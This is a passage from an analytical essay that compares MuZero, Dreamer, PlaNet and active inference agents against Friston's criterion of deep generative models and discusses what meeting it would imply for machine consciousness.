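MuZero's search compares fixed plans, whereas Dreamer's rollouts can include responsive ones. In MuZero's deterministic model, "look" leads to a single latent state, so the search tree can't have separate branches for a glow on the left and a glow on the right. MuZero may still learn a high value for looking from real experience of following the glow, but it can't work out the benefit by searching. Stochastic MuZero comes closer to responsive planning because its tree alternates between actions and chance outcomes. In Dreamer's rollouts, the sampled latent state can include a glow on either side, and the actor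 can react to it. If its model is good, Dreamer can therefore learn in imagination that looking is useful, although it maximizes only reward.

### A tree search with a different score

The agent most like MuZero in the active inference literature is the one Fountas, Sajid and colleagues describe in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, published a year after the MuZero paper. It uses a learned model to search a tree of imagined states, and a second network, which Fountas and colleagues call "habitual", learns to imitate the actions the search selects.

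| | MuZero | Agent of Fountas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method of comparison | Monte Carlo tree search | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Guide for the search | Policy network trained on visit counts | Habit network trained on chosen actions |
| Choice of action | By visit counts | By visit counts |
| Predicts observations | No | Yes, with a decoder |
| Score of a future | Predicted reward and value | Expected free energy |

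The score has three terms. The first is a preference for certain observations. Fountas and colleagues put the environment's rewards into this term, so it works much like a reward. The second and third are the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states and about its model's parameters. To estimate these two gains, the agent samples imagined states and the observations they would produce, and it repeats its predictions with random parts of the network switched off to see how much they vary.

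Fountas and colleagues compared versions of the agent whose score had one, two or all three terms. This is close to an ideal experiment for separating the effect of the score from the effect of comparing futures. In a task that required sorting objects by shape, the versions collected similar rewards, but those with information terms visited more positions and predicted rewards more accurately. In a more complex 3D environment, the full agent did considerably better than two model-free agents and about as well as a third, PPO2. Fountas and colleagues say it is unclear whether the full score has any significant advantage if the only goal is to maximize reward.

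The simulations in *Sophisticated Inference* vary the depth of planning as well as the score. The first set puts a rat in the same kind of T-shaped maze that van Oostrum and colleagues used, with a shock as the loss and a cue that is right 95% of the time. Each trial has two moves. A rat that planned two moves ahead went confidently to the cue until it had learned that the reward was always on the left, and on trial 16 of 32 it switched to going straight to the reward. A rat that planned one move ahead also visited the cue, though less confidently, and switched on trial 10. Friston and colleagues then made the cue slightly unpleasant. The rat that planned two moves ahead still visited it, while the other stayed in the center for the whole experiment and learned nothing.

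Another rat cared only about reward and planned one move ahead. It had no reason to prefer the cue to staying where it was, so it found the cue only by chance. Friston and colleagues present the task as one that confounds agents guided by expected payoff, but it confounds only those that don't plan to use the cue. The reward is worth 2 and the shock −2, so the expected payoff is 0 for guessing and 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 for visiting the cue and following it. A reward-only rat that planned two moves ahead and expected to follow the cue would visit it first. The simulation doesn't include such a rat, so it can't show that the information term was essential.

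In the second set, a rat in an eight-by-eight maze tried to reach the center, and some squares gave mild shocks. This rat already knew where the shocks were, and its score contained no information term. With a horizon of one or three moves, it got stuck behind a barrier close to the center, because every way around it first led further from the center or through a shock. When only the horizon was changed, to four moves, the rat took the shortest path.

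The information term made a clear difference only when Friston and colleagues removed the rat's preference for the center and its knowledge of the shocks. Over 64 moves, a rat with the full score visited nearly every square. A rat without the information term had nothing to pursue. It made one move, went back to its starting square and stayed there.

### Whether the criterion includes the score

The score is arguably part of Friston's criterion. He says a mind selects the actions after which it expects the least surprise, and he excludes natural selection partly because it doesn't lower expected surprise. Taken literally, this could exclude agents that maximize reward.

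Reward is easy to convert into surprise. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 1, the preferred probabilities are 27% and 73%, so the unrewarded outcome has a surprise of 1.31 and the rewarded one 0.31. The action with the highest expected reward is then also the one with the lowest expected surprise. Da Costa and colleagues' *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* goes further, arguing that any reinforcement learning agent that fits active inference's assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. If so, this part of the score rules out very little. The implicit model may also exist only in the theorist's description, in which case it doesn't show what MuZero or Dreamer contains.

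Researchers in the field disagree about the form of the information term and whether the score should include it. Kenny doesn't use expected free energy. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) uses expected free energy to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The paper recounts that simply extending variational free energy into the future doesn't make an agent explore, and that this led to a rival score, the free energy of the expected future. Akgül and colleagues argue that the usual derivation leaves out a simplification. In their version, the part of the objective that governs action contains only preferred outcomes and a bonus for varied actions, which is close to what DreamerV3's actor maximizes. They also write that active inference has so far brought no major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods.

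Their own agent is an example of the reverse. It has an objective from active inference but almost none of the counterfactual depth that Friston describes. It learns a distribution over the total reward that follows each action, but it has no model of how one state leads to the next, so it can't feed the result of one imagined action into another. It still improved results on a wide range of control tasks.

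The criterion therefore doesn't require the score that active inference uses. Friston's wording concerns how far a model reaches and how many futures it contains, and the reward-only agents in Fountas and colleagues and in *Sophisticated Inference* compare futures in the same way as agents that use the full score. MuZero meets the condition of comparing alternative futures each time it moves, within a narrow range of actions, and Dreamer meets it over the course of its training.

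MuZero's model can represent the corridor after a left or right turn, but it can't represent the agent having learned something by looking at the wall. This gap matters more than the lack of a particular score, because the score would need futures of that kind to apply to. Dreamer's model can come close to representing them, since its imagined states can include what the camera would have revealed.

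## Whether imagination confined to training counts

Dreamer compares futures during training but makes no comparisons when it later acts. The fourth condition requires an agent's actions to depend on a comparison made within it, but doesn't specify how long before the action that comparison may happen. Whether Dreamer meets the condition therefore depends on what it still uses when it acts, and on what it means to "have" a model.

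### What runs when a trained Dreamer acts

Suppose engineers train the corridor robot as a DreamerV3 agent, freeze its networks and deploy it. At each step, the robot updates its memory, infers the posterior state from the memory and the new camera image, and draws its next action from the actor's probabilities.

| Component | Runs when acting? | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Yes | Updates the memory in real and imagined sequences |
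| Encoder | Yes | Infers the latent states where rollouts start |
| Actor | Yes | Chooses the imagined actions |
| Dynamics predictor | No | Supplies the prior state at each imagined step |
| Reward and continuation heads | No | Predict rewards and the end of the episode |
| Critic | No | Estimates the return beyond the rollout |
| Decoder | No | Makes the latent states informative about images |

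In Hafner and colleagues' equations for DreamerV3, the components in the first three rows use nothing from the last four, so an engineer could delete the last four and the robot would behave exactly as before. The robot could still imagine if only the decoder were deleted, but without the others it could not produce the next z when there is no image, or tell a good future from a bad one.

The frozen robot still uses part of the world model, because the sequence model runs at every step. The sequence model takes in the last action, so a robot that has just turned left has a different memory from one that has just turned right, even before either receives a new image. The robot is therefore still using a model of what its actions lead to, but it applies that model once per step, and only to the action it has already taken. It never computes the memory that would follow from taking the other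 turn at the fork.

### The same model with and without search

PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, has nearly the same world model but uses it to choose each action, whereas Dreamer imagines only during training. PlaNet has no actor or critic, so it must search for every action. In Hafner and colleagues' setup, it starts each decision by drawing 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions. It runs its model forward under each sequence, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the best 100 sequences. It then draws another 1,000 that resemble those 100, and repeats the process until it has done ten rounds. If most of the best sequences begin with a left turn, most of the next candidates will too. PlaNet carries out only the first action of the final plan. When the next observation arrives, it discards the rest and starts again from random sequences. Each decision takes 10,000 imagined sequences, or 120,000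 imagined steps.

PlaNet's performance depended on this search. A version that took the best of 1,000 random sequences did worse on all six tasks. The learned model was also good enough to search in. PlaNet scored between 85% and 101% of what Hafner and colleagues got by running the same search with a perfect simulator.

The first Dreamer scored more than twice as high as PlaNet on average, without searching when it acted. This is weak evidence against searching, because Dreamer also had a value function, whose estimates include rewards more than 12 decisions away, which PlaNet ignores. Hafner and colleagues also trained an actor without a value function and found it much more sensitive to rollout length than the agent with one. The difference in scores may therefore be due more to the value function than to when the agent imagines.

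Comparing PlaNet with a frozen Dreamer helps distinguish having a model from using it to choose actions. Suppose each controls a robot that has learned to turn left at a fork, and an engineer then edits both models so that they no longer predict a reward in the left arm. The PlaNet robot now turns right, because it uses the edited model to choose its action. The Dreamer robot still turns left, because its actor doesn't use predicted rewards when choosing actions. If Dreamer were still training, its robot would turn left at first, then change as its actor learned from new imagined rollouts, even if it never visited the left arm again.

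Active inference researchers have built agents that can choose actions either by comparing imagined rollouts or by following a trained policy. In *Bayesian Policy Selection Using Active Inference*, Çatal, Nauta and colleagues (2019) trained a world model by minimizing free energy on a version of the MountainCar task. The agent received only noisy observations of the car's position, and its preferences came from five runs in which the researchers drove the car. It could sample random action sequences, score the resulting rollouts by expected free energy and take the first action of the best one. It could also follow a "habit" policy, a network trained to choose actions with low expected free energy. With the trained habit policy, the car reached the top from every starting position.

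Çatal and colleagues call the second method amortized inference, meaning that a network learns in advance to give answers that the agent would otherwise compute each time. They recommend it as a way to avoid cumbersome sampling and don't treat it as a departure from active inference. Anyone who excludes Dreamer because it imagines only in training would also have to exclude this agent whenever it follows its habit. One could accept that, since the word "habit" already suggests a contrast with planning. But the example shows that an agent can be built on active inference throughout and still act without simulating anything.

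### Four ways of having a model

When Friston writes that a system has a deep model, he could mean that the system consults the model now, that it could consult it, that the model shaped its policy in the past, or merely that the model is stored inside it. The meaning we choose affects which of four agents count as having a deep model: the frozen Dreamer, a Dreamer that keeps learning as it acts, a Dreamer stripped to its actor and the two networks that feed it, and a MuZero that picks moves directly from its policy network, with its search switched off.

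| | Consults the model now | Could consult it | Model shaped its policy | Model is stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Dreamer | No | Only if someone adds a search | Yes | Yes |
| Dreamer still learning | In training, between or alongside its actions | Yes | Yes, and it still does | Yes |
| Stripped Dreamer | No | No | Yes | Only the memory update |
| MuZero without search | No | Yes, if someone restores the search | Yes | Yes |

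The first reading is closest to Friston's description of a system that simulates several futures and selects among them. But on this reading, PlaNet would gain and lose a deep model many times a second, because it repeats each chosen action for two to eight frames and consults its model only on the first. An agent seems to keep its model between the moments when it consults it. A chess player who makes the first ten moves from memory, for example, still has the ability to think ahead.

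This favors the second reading, and Whyte and colleagues support a similar view. On their account, a belief can be conscious without informing the choice among policies (here, sequences of actions), as long as it could. They compare this view to dispositional theories of consciousness in philosophy.

One of the simulations they review shows why the difference matters. An agent saw a brief image and, in one condition, had to report it. When no report was required, activity at the upper level of its model fell and the simulated P3b brain wave disappeared. But its belief about the image was still precise enough for it to report the image almost every time if asked. A later experiment likewise found that people had a large P3b when an image they consciously saw mattered to the task, and none when it didn't. If only beliefs in use were conscious, people would not consciously see images they didn't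 have to report.

This argument doesn't transfer directly to Dreamer, because Whyte and colleagues are asking which beliefs are conscious, not which systems have deep models. They also assume that the system has a process for choosing among policies. The frozen Dreamer's posterior state informs its actions at every step, so its beliefs are in use, but it has no process that could use them to compare alternative sequences of actions. MuZero without search has such a process but doesn't run it.

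An obvious objection to the second reading is that "could" is vague. A French speaker who happens to be silent can speak French in a much stronger sense than someone who would need two years of lessons. MuZero without search resembles the silent speaker, because its networks were trained to work with a search that someone only has to turn back on. The frozen Dreamer falls in between. It still has a dynamics predictor, a reward head and a critic, so an engineer could add PlaNet's search without training anything. But the resulting agent might choose badly, as Chang and colleagues' agent did when they first added search to it. It seems reasonable to count a capacity only if the agent could use it without new parts or retraining, which excludes the frozen Dreamer.

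The third reading is the most favorable to Dreamer, and Friston's contrast between minds and natural selection gives that reading some support. Dreamer's training belongs with minds in this contrast because its rollouts are simulated futures, most of which never happen, and they influence a single actor.

However, this reading makes the verdict depend on an agent's history. Suppose two stripped robots have identical networks and perform the same computations, but one learned from imagined trips and the other from real ones. Only the first would have a deep model. The reading also counts selection that happened outside the agent. An engineer could train one Dreamer in a data center and copy the result into a hundred delivery robots. The selection among futures would have taken place before the robots existed, and none of them would ever have selected among futures itself. Although the process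 that shaped them was much more like planning than evolution is, the robots would resemble Friston's virus, which also inherited its responses from a selection process outside it.

Merely storing a deep model is too weak a criterion for having one. A robot could carry a complete chess program that no other part of it ever uses. By that criterion, deleting the program would remove the robot's deep model without changing anything it did.

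The case for Dreamer is therefore strongest when it keeps learning. One continuing system then simulates futures, compares their returns and changes its own policy as a result. The delay before it acts on the results varies. The first Dreamer alternated between a batch of training updates and a whole episode with fixed networks, so nothing it imagined could affect its actions until the next episode. DreamerV3 trains while it interacts with its environment, so the delay can be much shorter.

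The longer delay between imagining and acting doesn't seem to be a good reason to exclude Dreamer's imagination. People also decide in advance what to do if a situation arises, then do it without thinking it through again. A bigger difference is that Dreamer's rollouts start from stored moments, not from its current situation. A robot using Dreamer that reaches an unfamiliar fork has to rely on its actor to generalize from forks it has imagined before, whereas PlaNet or MuZero would start a search from the new fork.

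On balance, a Dreamer that is still learning meets the fourth condition, though more loosely than an agent that searches before each action. Once its weights are frozen, Dreamer no longer plans and only acts on the policy it learned from earlier planning.

### What search adds to MuZero's play

MuZero's trained networks can choose actions with or without search, so researchers can measure how much the agent gains by consulting its model before it acts. With a single simulation, MuZero follows its policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it still played Atari games well, and suggested that by the end of training the policy network had learned most of what search could add. In Ms. Pacman, search still improved play at every stage of training, but much less than in Go, where longer searches also continued to help.

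Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero on Ms. Pacman with only six search simulations per move, too few to try all eight actions, and it learned to play effectively.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the purposes that search serves. They used eight environments:

- two Atari games, Ms. Pacman and Hero
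- Minipacman, a simplified Pacman with changing mazes
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets
- Go on a 9-by-9 board
- three simulated bodies to control: Acrobot (a double pendulum that the agent has to swing up and balance), Cheetah and Humanoid

In full MuZero, search supplies the training targets, chooses the actions that produce training data, and chooses the actions when the agent is tested. Hamrick and colleagues removed these uses in different combinations. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

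| Version | Training targets | Actions in training | Actions in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of lookahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step of lookahead | Full search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Policy network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

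Using search in training raised the median by about 44 points, and using it in tests as well added about 10 more. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning is most useful for learning, because it provides better targets and leads the agent to more informative experience. The Learn version is the closest to Dreamer, since it uses its model only to improve a policy, which also gathers the data.

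The medians conceal large differences between environments:

| Environment | Learn | Data | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |

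The last column shows how much of its performance MuZero keeps when it stops searching in tests. In Hero it loses nothing. In Go, it wins 40% of games instead of 72% against a program that plays like a strong amateur, and in Acrobot it loses two-thirds of its score. In Sokoban, the proportion of puzzles it fails to solve rises from 3% to 15%, although the loss looks modest on this scale.

The Acrobot results also show that the quality of the model matters. The Learn version earned essentially no reward there, but it earned some when Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to predict observations. Predicting observations made little difference to full MuZero, so it may matter more to an agent that uses its model only for learning, as Dreamer does.

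In most environments, limiting the depth of the search tree during training made little difference to the resulting policy. Even in Sokoban and Go, a depth of two steps gave reasonable results. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but hurt in Minipacman.

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether searching before acting helps most in unfamiliar situations, where a policy learned in advance is least reliable. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then tested it on new ones. Search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with a perfect simulator helped more, but scores leveled off well below those of an agent trained directly on such mazes. A frozen Dreamer might therefore lose less by not searching than expected, at least in mazes like these.

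### Why later studies found larger benefits

Other studies have found that search helps more than this. He et al., for instance, measured substantial gains in all three of their environments. The results differ partly because the studies tested different environments. Hamrick et al. found small gains in most of theirs but large ones in Go and Acrobot. Search that was useful earlier in training can also add little at the end of a long run, because the policy network has learned to imitate it. Agents whose policies imitate the search less well should benefit more from it.

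Errors in the value function explain some of the other disappointing results with search. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that tried every action without guidance from the policy network, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. The model could not be at fault, so the likely cause was that the value network misjudged actions the policy rarely takes. Chang and colleagues' agent had the same weakness, and search helped once they corrected it. Better training can correct such errors, so the disappointing results they caused do not reflect a general limit on what an agent gains by looking ahead.

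These scores measure how useful search is, not whether an agent compares futures. In Hero, MuZero scores the same with and without search, but it compares imagined futures only when search is on. It then chooses each action based on that comparison, and a different result could have led to a different action.

### Foresight without a world model

The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent with no explicit search cannot look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban without a world model. The agent was not trained to predict the consequences of its actions, and it had no procedure for running rollouts. However, it had a recurrent network that updated its internal state several times before each move.

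Sokoban is a good test because boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues trained simple probes on the agent's internal state and found that this state encoded where the agent would later go and in which directions it would push the boxes. A probe can succeed merely because an agent's behavior is predictable, so they also changed the internal state to encode a different route. The agent then tended to follow that route, which shows that it used these representations to choose its moves.

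The agent therefore forms something like a plan while it acts, although no component is labeled a model or a planner. If its network forms that plan by working out where different pushes would lead, the agent may satisfy the strictest of the four readings. But Friston's criterion requires the agent to compare its route with others, so encoding the route it will take is not enough.

This also qualifies the verdict on the frozen Dreamer. None of the components that run when it acts performs explicit rollouts, but its memory or its actor could have learned to look ahead in some other way. It has less opportunity to look ahead than the Sokoban agent, because it updates its memory only once per step. Researchers could check by training a probe to predict, from the robot's memory at the fork, where it will be ten moves later. They would then need to alter the part of the memory that the probe reads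 and see whether the robot takes a different route. To show that it compares alternatives, they would also have to find a representation of the arm it does not enter.

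## What meeting the criterion would show about consciousness

Suppose engineers built a Dreamer robot that fully met all four conditions. It would predict its camera images, look far enough ahead to plan, compare several courses of action from wherever it stood, and act on the result. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel in taking "conscious" to mean that there is something it is like to be the system in question. Whether the robot would be conscious in this sense depends on which claim about depth is true.

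| Claim about depth | Agent with depth | Agent without depth |
|---|---|---|
| It is necessary for consciousness | May be conscious | Not conscious |
| It is sufficient for consciousness | Conscious | May be conscious |
| It separates conscious from unconscious systems among those that maintain themselves | Conscious if it maintains itself, otherwise no verdict | Not conscious if it maintains itself, otherwise no verdict |

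Friston's wording fits the last claim best. He writes in his abstract that a mind arises when "self-evidencing", the way a lasting system raises the evidence for its own existence, gains temporal thickness. He also writes that the self-evidencing of creatures that move around becomes self-consciousness "if, and only if" they model the consequences of their actions. That statement does not cover a system that plans without maintaining itself.

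His wording is not precise enough to rely on heavily, though. His glossary defines consciousness simply as approximate Bayesian inference, which would include the virus that his argument excludes. He also lists reinforcement learning among the theories that can be linked to minimizing surprise without implying any conscious processing. This doesn't necessarily rule out MuZero and Dreamer, because he goes on to say that minimizing *expected* surprise makes the difference, and an agent that plans does something close to that.

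His evidence that depth matters comes from people. Someone who has lost consciousness shows only reflexes, which deal with the here and now. Researchers who study patients with minimal consciousness often ask them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis, which requires them to simulate something that isn't happening. These observations make depth a reasonable sign of consciousness in humans. They are weaker evidence that depth is necessary, because a patient could be conscious and still unable to imagine tennis on request. They also don't show what depth would do without a living body, since every patient has one.

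### A reward that someone assigned

By Friston's loosest standard, a computer running MuZero maintains itself, because it lasts and keeps returning to characteristic states, as an oil drop does. But MuZero's model doesn't contribute to this. The model is used to search for winning chess moves, and the computer lasts equally well if MuZero loses. By contrast, a vegan's meal planning helps keep the vegan alive.

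People don't seem to choose their basic goals either, since evolution gave them hunger and fear. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a system's existence depends on reaching its goal than to ask where the goal came from.

The robot with the charging light seems to do better than MuZero here, because it stops working if it never reaches its charger, but its preferences need not keep it charged. An engineer could swap the two numbers in its C array, so that it prefers the light to be off 90% of the time. The mismatch with its preferences would then be 0.03 for staying off the charger and 0.96 for moving onto it, so it would stay where it is until its battery was flat. Its model would be unchanged, and so just as deep. A flat battery also isn't death, because someone can carry the robot to the charger and it will resume with the same arrays.

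That robot, the simulated reader and the maze agent all use active inference, but none of them maintains itself. If Friston's proposal covers only systems that maintain themselves, it doesn't apply to most of the agents that researchers in his field have built.

### When the right model would be enough

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system does, whatever the system is made of. Computational functionalists add that what matters is the computations it performs, so a computer that performed the right ones would be conscious. On this view, not being alive wouldn't prevent MuZero and Dreamer from being conscious.

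A well-known thought experiment supports this position. Surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the cells did, so the person's behavior never changes. It seems unlikely that replacing a single cell would affect consciousness, and odd that consciousness could fade while the person went on talking about it as before. The easiest way to avoid both conclusions is to accept that a silicon brain can be conscious.

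Seth doubts that silicon parts could do everything neurons do. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. He accepts that difficulties like this don't disprove functionalism, but they make the neuron-replacement thought experiment less persuasive, because it assumes that one can separate what a neuron does from what it is made of.

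Even if the thought experiment works, it gives little reason to think Dreamer is conscious. The silicon brain keeps everything that the original brain did, whereas Dreamer has only a few of a brain's abilities. A functionalist would also have to show that a deep model is the part that matters. Friston offers some support for this in his abstract, where he describes consciousness as "nothing more than inference about *my* future". MuZero's planning is also real planning. Seth grants that a computer playing chess really does play a version of it, because intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system does. If being conscious consisted in comparing possible futures, MuZero would actually be conscious.

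The claim that depth is sufficient for a mind faces a difficulty, because comparing futures requires so little. The charging robot does it with four small tables, and a person could do the same sums with a pencil. If the claim were true, those sums would amount to a mind. A functionalist could accept this and add that the mind is a very slight one, or could require further abilities and so give up the claim that depth is sufficient.

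Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, raise a similar problem for other proposed signs of consciousness. One proposed sign is that a system represents its own representations. An error signal does this in a minimal way, because it represents how wrong a prediction was, and on their account even single cells can be described as having such signals. They conclude that such computational signs are at best necessary for consciousness. Necessary conditions still help us judge unfamiliar machines, because failing any one of them rules a machine out. If consciousness required an agent to compare futures internally, for instance, we could rule out a Dreamer with frozen weights, unless its networks had learned some hidden way of looking ahead. A Dreamer that was still learning would remain a candidate.

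### Simulating a conscious system and being one

Wiese and Friston argue that a computer could perform every computation associated with consciousness and still not be conscious, because the right kind of system has to perform them. Their example is a digital assistant good enough to pass for a person in conversation. It would continue to exist even if it answered every question with nonsense, whereas a person needs a roughly accurate model of the world to survive.

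In practice, an assistant's existence does depend on its answers in a way, because a company would soon withdraw one that talked nonsense. But the company keeps the assistant running, whereas an animal's own activity keeps its body going. This difference seems to be the stronger part of their case.

The other part concerns the system's causal structure. A Markov blanket is the boundary through which a system and its surroundings affect each other, such as an animal's senses and muscles. The physical states inside the blanket hold the animal's beliefs about what lies outside. When an ordinary computer simulates the animal in its habitat, the beliefs, senses and habitat are all numbers in memory, and one number can affect another only through the processor. The simulated animal has a Markov blanket, but it isn't the computer's own blanket, which stays the same whatever the computer simulates.

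Wiese and Friston argue that a blanket has to follow from how the whole physical system behaves over time. A critic could object that some physical part of the computer must hold the simulated beliefs, but on their view that alone doesn't justify drawing a blanket around that part.

MuZero and Dreamer don't simulate an animal, so the argument applies to them only in part. When MuZero plays Go against itself, its opponent and the board are numbers in a computer too. The argument counts less against a Dreamer controlling the corridor robot, because its latent states are about a real corridor, which affects them through a camera and which it can affect through its wheels. Its imagined trips at night wouldn't count against it either, since Wiese and Friston allow that a brain cut off from all sensation and movement might be conscious, provided it could work normally once reconnected.

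The robot's computations pass through a separate processor, and its existence doesn't depend on them. Both facts still count against it. Wiese and Friston don't object to silicon as such, so the same networks might fare better on a chip whose parts acted on one another directly. Two robots could then make the same choices for the same reasons, and only one would be a candidate for consciousness. It is hard to see why the route a signal takes should matter this much, since signals in the brain also pass through intermediate cells.

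### Tying consciousness to life

Seth argues that consciousness probably belongs only to living things, a view he calls biological naturalism. He thinks consciousness is more like rain, which a computer can simulate without getting wet, because rain depends on what water is and does. If consciousness is instead like chess, which a computer can actually play, a good enough program could have it.

Seth's positive case starts from the claim that the brain predicts the state of the body as well as the outside world, and does so mainly to keep the body within safe limits. He suggests that this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while sights appear as objects in space. Every cell also works to keep itself alive. For example, some of the electrical spikes that neurons send appear to protect the neurons from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so there is no clear level at which the processes of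 life end and computation begins.

Cells also continually rebuild themselves. MuZero and Dreamer produce moves and update their weights, but they play no part in making or repairing the chips they run on, just as a car factory produces cars but not itself. Engineers can also copy the weights to a new machine when the old one breaks, whereas nobody can copy one person's brain activity into another's brain and expect it to work.

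A robot that had to manage its own energy and protect its own structure would come closer to meeting Seth's conditions for consciousness. Seth accepts that such a robot could really regulate itself, though not biologically, but it wouldn't produce itself. He doesn't require a conscious system to be carbon-based, so something artificial could qualify if it were alive in the relevant sense.

Seth's case against assuming that computation is enough for consciousness is stronger than his case that life is required. He points out that every system we know to be conscious is alive, but they all also have evolved nervous systems, and we can't tell from these examples which shared feature matters. He admits that his case isn't conclusive.

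Seth's view is compatible with Friston's. Seth doesn't think that all living things are conscious, and he leaves open what distinguishes the ones that are. It could be the depth of their generative models, in which case depth would distinguish conscious systems from others among those that already maintain themselves. MuZero and Dreamer would then have a good part of what distinguishes a vegan from a virus, but they would lack the self-maintenance that vegans and viruses share.

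### A model of one's own control

Other active inference researchers think consciousness requires more than depth. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, argues that choosing actions by expected free energy does not by itself produce experience. The agent must also estimate how far it can rely on its actions to bring about what it needs, over periods ranging from a single movement to its life in general. For instance, a robot whose wheels had started to slip might detect that its turns kept ending in the wrong place and rely less on all its plans. Deane calls this estimate "subjective valuation" and considers it the basis of consciousness.

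Neither standard MuZero nor standard Dreamer has anything like it. MuZero's values estimate expected reward, not how far to trust its model. Dreamer with Plan2Explore comes closest. It measures disagreement among several predictions, but uses the result to find unfamiliar states rather than to judge how much control it has.

Psychedelic drugs can cause experiences that people describe as having no self at all. This is an objection to theories like Deane's, because such experiences should be impossible if consciousness requires a model of oneself. Deane replies that the valuation can continue when the usual sense of self has broken down. The objection also bears on Friston's view that consciousness necessarily involves self-consciousness.

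Safron (2022), in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, argues that consciousness requires a model that is coherent in space, time and cause, in a system that controls an embodied agent. Each thing in the model needs a place relative to other things, and changes need to follow regular patterns. Otherwise, Safron argues, there would be no world to experience. Dreamer partly meets this requirement, since it predicts how scenes change as a simulated body moves, although important objects sometimes fade from DreamerV3's reconstructions. MuZero meets less of it, since its search can continue past checkmate and nothing in its training requires the states it predicts to form a coherent scene.

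### Systems very different from us

Whyte and colleagues make the most cautious claim, since they apply their condition for conscious beliefs only to humans and animals with similar brains. They remain agnostic about systems vastly different from us, and they allow that an unconscious creature could behave just as active inference describes.

This caution follows from their method, which matches the beliefs in a model to what people report seeing. The method works because nobody doubts that the people are conscious, so the only question is what they are conscious of. Whether Dreamer is conscious at all is in dispute. Engineers could train it to press one button when shown a red door and another when shown a blue one. Its button presses would show that information about the color had reached the actor, but the engineers could learn that by examining its networks.
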